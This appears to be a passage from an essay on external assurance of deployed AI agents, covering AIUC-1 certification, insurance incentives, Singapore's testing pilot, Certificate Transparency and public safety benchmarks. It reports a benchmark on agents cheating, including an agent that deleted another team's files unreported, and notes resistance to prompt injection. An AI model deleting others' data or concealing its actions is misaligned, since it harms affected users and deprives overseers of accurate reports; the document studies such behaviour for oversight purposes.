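Several substantial companies were early adopters of AIUC-1 certification, including UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, according to LRQA, a certification company that works with AIUC. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says that certification let "leading insurers" write AI-specific cover for the first time, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. These few examples don't show how many firms hold the certificate, and an early adopter might drop it after a year.

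Still, this is some of the best evidence that deployers will submit to repeated testing by a young company. AIUC resembles a small safety project in some ways, and one of its founders used to run operations at METR. But it raised $15 million in its first funding round, so it had much more money than El-Bey. The investor Nat Friedman has backed both AIUC and ElevenLabs, so ElevenLabs isn't clearly an independent deployer in the strict sense.

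AIUC-1 probably appeals to these companies because it helps them sell. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get certified would be that buyers ask for it. A company with 50 large customers may have to answer 50 security questionnaires, and it can use one certificate to answer many of the questions. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification in October 2026. The AICPA governs the SOC 2 reports that buyers already ask for, so its involvement may make the new certificate familiar to them.

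An insurance discount would have less influence than customers do. If the example deployer pays $50,000 a year for cover, a discount of slightly more than 20% would persuade it to adopt the tool at q = 0.6. At q = 0.25, even free insurance would be worth $100,000 too little to persuade it. An insurer could then persuade the deployer only by refusing to cover it without the tool, and only if going uninsured would cost the deployer more than $150,000 a year, perhaps because its customers insist on cover.

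Insurers have imposed conditions like this before. After heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers began refusing, around 2021, to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires, for example, a code sent to a phone as well as a password. This precaution was cheap, and insurers had seen many attacks it would have stopped. They have much less experience of accidents caused by AI agents, so they can't yet judge as confidently which oversight tools reduce claims.

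Cyber insurers may also create demand for tamper-evident records. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, saying the company had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication. Travelers found out only after a ransomware attack, and the manufacturer agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that covers an AI agent might likewise want proof that a person approved every large payment. El-Bey could offer VERITAS to insurers as well as to deployers.

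The AIUC-1 certificate has weaknesses as evidence. A company chooses its own auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, so it earns more if more companies pass. Zeltser also reports the founders' reply that AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified caused accidents. This does give AIUC an incentive to be careful that most auditors lack, but the incentive is weaker for rare accidents, because an insurer can collect premiums for years before a large claim arrives.

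In its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, permissions, human approvals and the results of its actions. This is close to what VERITAS records. In AIUC's example, a bank whose agent might issue an unauthorised refund could show that it had limited the agent's payments, logged its tool calls and had a tester try to make the agent exceed its authority. The example doesn't require the bank to keep records that its customers could check.

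### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has tried what the trust view recommends. In February 2025 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested finished applications in their actual settings, not just the underlying models.

The work was harder than running a standard benchmark. Deployers and testers first had to agree on which failures mattered, which depended on the application. A hospital that summarises medical reports worries about a summary that leaves out a diagnosis, while a bank worries about bad advice. Deployers often had no suitable test data, so someone had to create it. In a complicated application, testers who checked only the final answer could miss the step that had gone wrong. Testers also used AI models to grade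 large numbers of answers, which saved time, but people had to check the grading.

These difficulties mostly come from cost and skill. They suggest that a pilot reassures the buyer and also gets work done that the deployer's own staff may not know how to do. A solo developer would struggle to repeat that work for many customers, because much of what one deployer learns about its failures won't apply to the next.

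The pilot is evidence against the idea that deployers always avoid outsiders, since 17 of them let a tester in. But they volunteered, may have wanted a good relationship with the government, and agreed to much less than letting the tester publish whatever it found. In July 2025 the organisers followed the pilot with a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continued to match deployers with testers. Evidence of adoption would be some of the original 17 continuing to pay for tests at full price. If most did, the trust view would be much better supported. If most stopped when the help ended, cost would look like the larger obstacle.

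### How browsers forced certificates into the open

A tamper-evident public record has become nearly universal once before, on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate to confirm the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

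Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which they published as a technical standard in 2013. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to public logs built on Merkle trees, which OpenTimestamps also uses. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Browsers check for them when loading a site. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

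Certificate authorities had little reason to record their certificates in public logs voluntarily, so Google made Chrome require it in stages, starting in 2015 with the most expensive type of certificate. That September, the logs showed that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's sites without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in a few minutes by searching the logs, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for unregistered addresses.

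Chrome extended the requirement to all new certificates issued after April 30, 2018. Apple followed that October, and Firefox in 2025. A 2019 study by Emily Stark and colleagues, several of them at Google, found that the rollout had caused few problems for users.

Several things made this possible:

- A handful of browsers stood between certificate authorities and the public, so an authority whose certificates Chrome rejected had almost nothing to sell.
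- Most website owners had nothing to install, because the authorities did the work.
- Certificates were already visible to anyone who visited a site, so publishing them revealed little, apart from the names of some private servers.
- Google and other large companies ran the logs for free.

Browsers' refusal of unlogged certificates also solved the problem of missing entries, which tamper-evident records can't solve alone. A certificate authority can leave a certificate out of the logs, but the certificate then won't work in the main browsers. The AI equivalent would be a payment network that rejected any agent's payment that lacked a publicly timestamped receipt. The bank could then no longer leave an agent's payment out of the log and still have it go through.

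No company controls access to AI agents' work the way browsers control access to websites. Agents send emails, edit files and advise customers through thousands of different systems, and much of what they do is confidential. Payment networks, cloud providers and government agencies could each set a rule for the work that passes through them. PRML's developer hopes an organisation will do this on a small scale by refusing evaluations without a PRML receipt.

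Certificate Transparency also created a role for small outsiders, though large companies ran most of the logs. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, founder of the small certificate company SSLMate, searched the logs and found more than 100 further certificates that Symantec's business had issued improperly. He didn't need Symantec to install anything or agree to an audit. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. If AI records ever become public by default, small safety projects may do better by analysing them than by selling the software that produces them.

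### Tests that need no consent

Outsiders can already test AI models without asking deployers. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that reports how models behave on safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Some tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, and others measure how agents behave while working for users.

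*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted something another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%.

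A deployer can use these results at almost no cost. If the bank has two models to choose from, it can pick the one that cheats less without adding a supplier, keeping a log or hiring a lawyer. The right choice still depends on the job, because Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in documents and web pages.

Gray Swan avoids the problem of finding a willing deployer, but it has its own conflicts of interest. It pays for the public tests itself under a written policy, and it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, but this secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to check the results. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about how independent such evaluators are and how good their science is.

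A model's score can't show how a particular deployer uses the model. An agent that cheats in 4% of runs but can only draft emails may be safer than one that cheats in 1% and can move money. Gray Swan's tracker doesn't cover a bank's instructions to its assistant, the accounts the assistant can reach or whether anyone reads the alerts. AIUC argued to the Financial Stability Board that testing only the underlying model can't establish whether a deployment is properly controlled. The argument is correct, though AIUC benefits from it because it sells tests of deployments.

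Outsiders can learn somewhat more by posing as customers. A consumer group could ask a bank's public assistant the same mortgage question 200 times, with different incomes and debts, and publish how often the answer was wrong. The bank wouldn't need to agree, although its terms of use might forbid automated questions. The group would see only the answers, so it couldn't tell whether the bank had noticed the mistakes or how many real customers had acted on them. It also couldn't test an agent that works only inside the bank, such as one that edits loan files.
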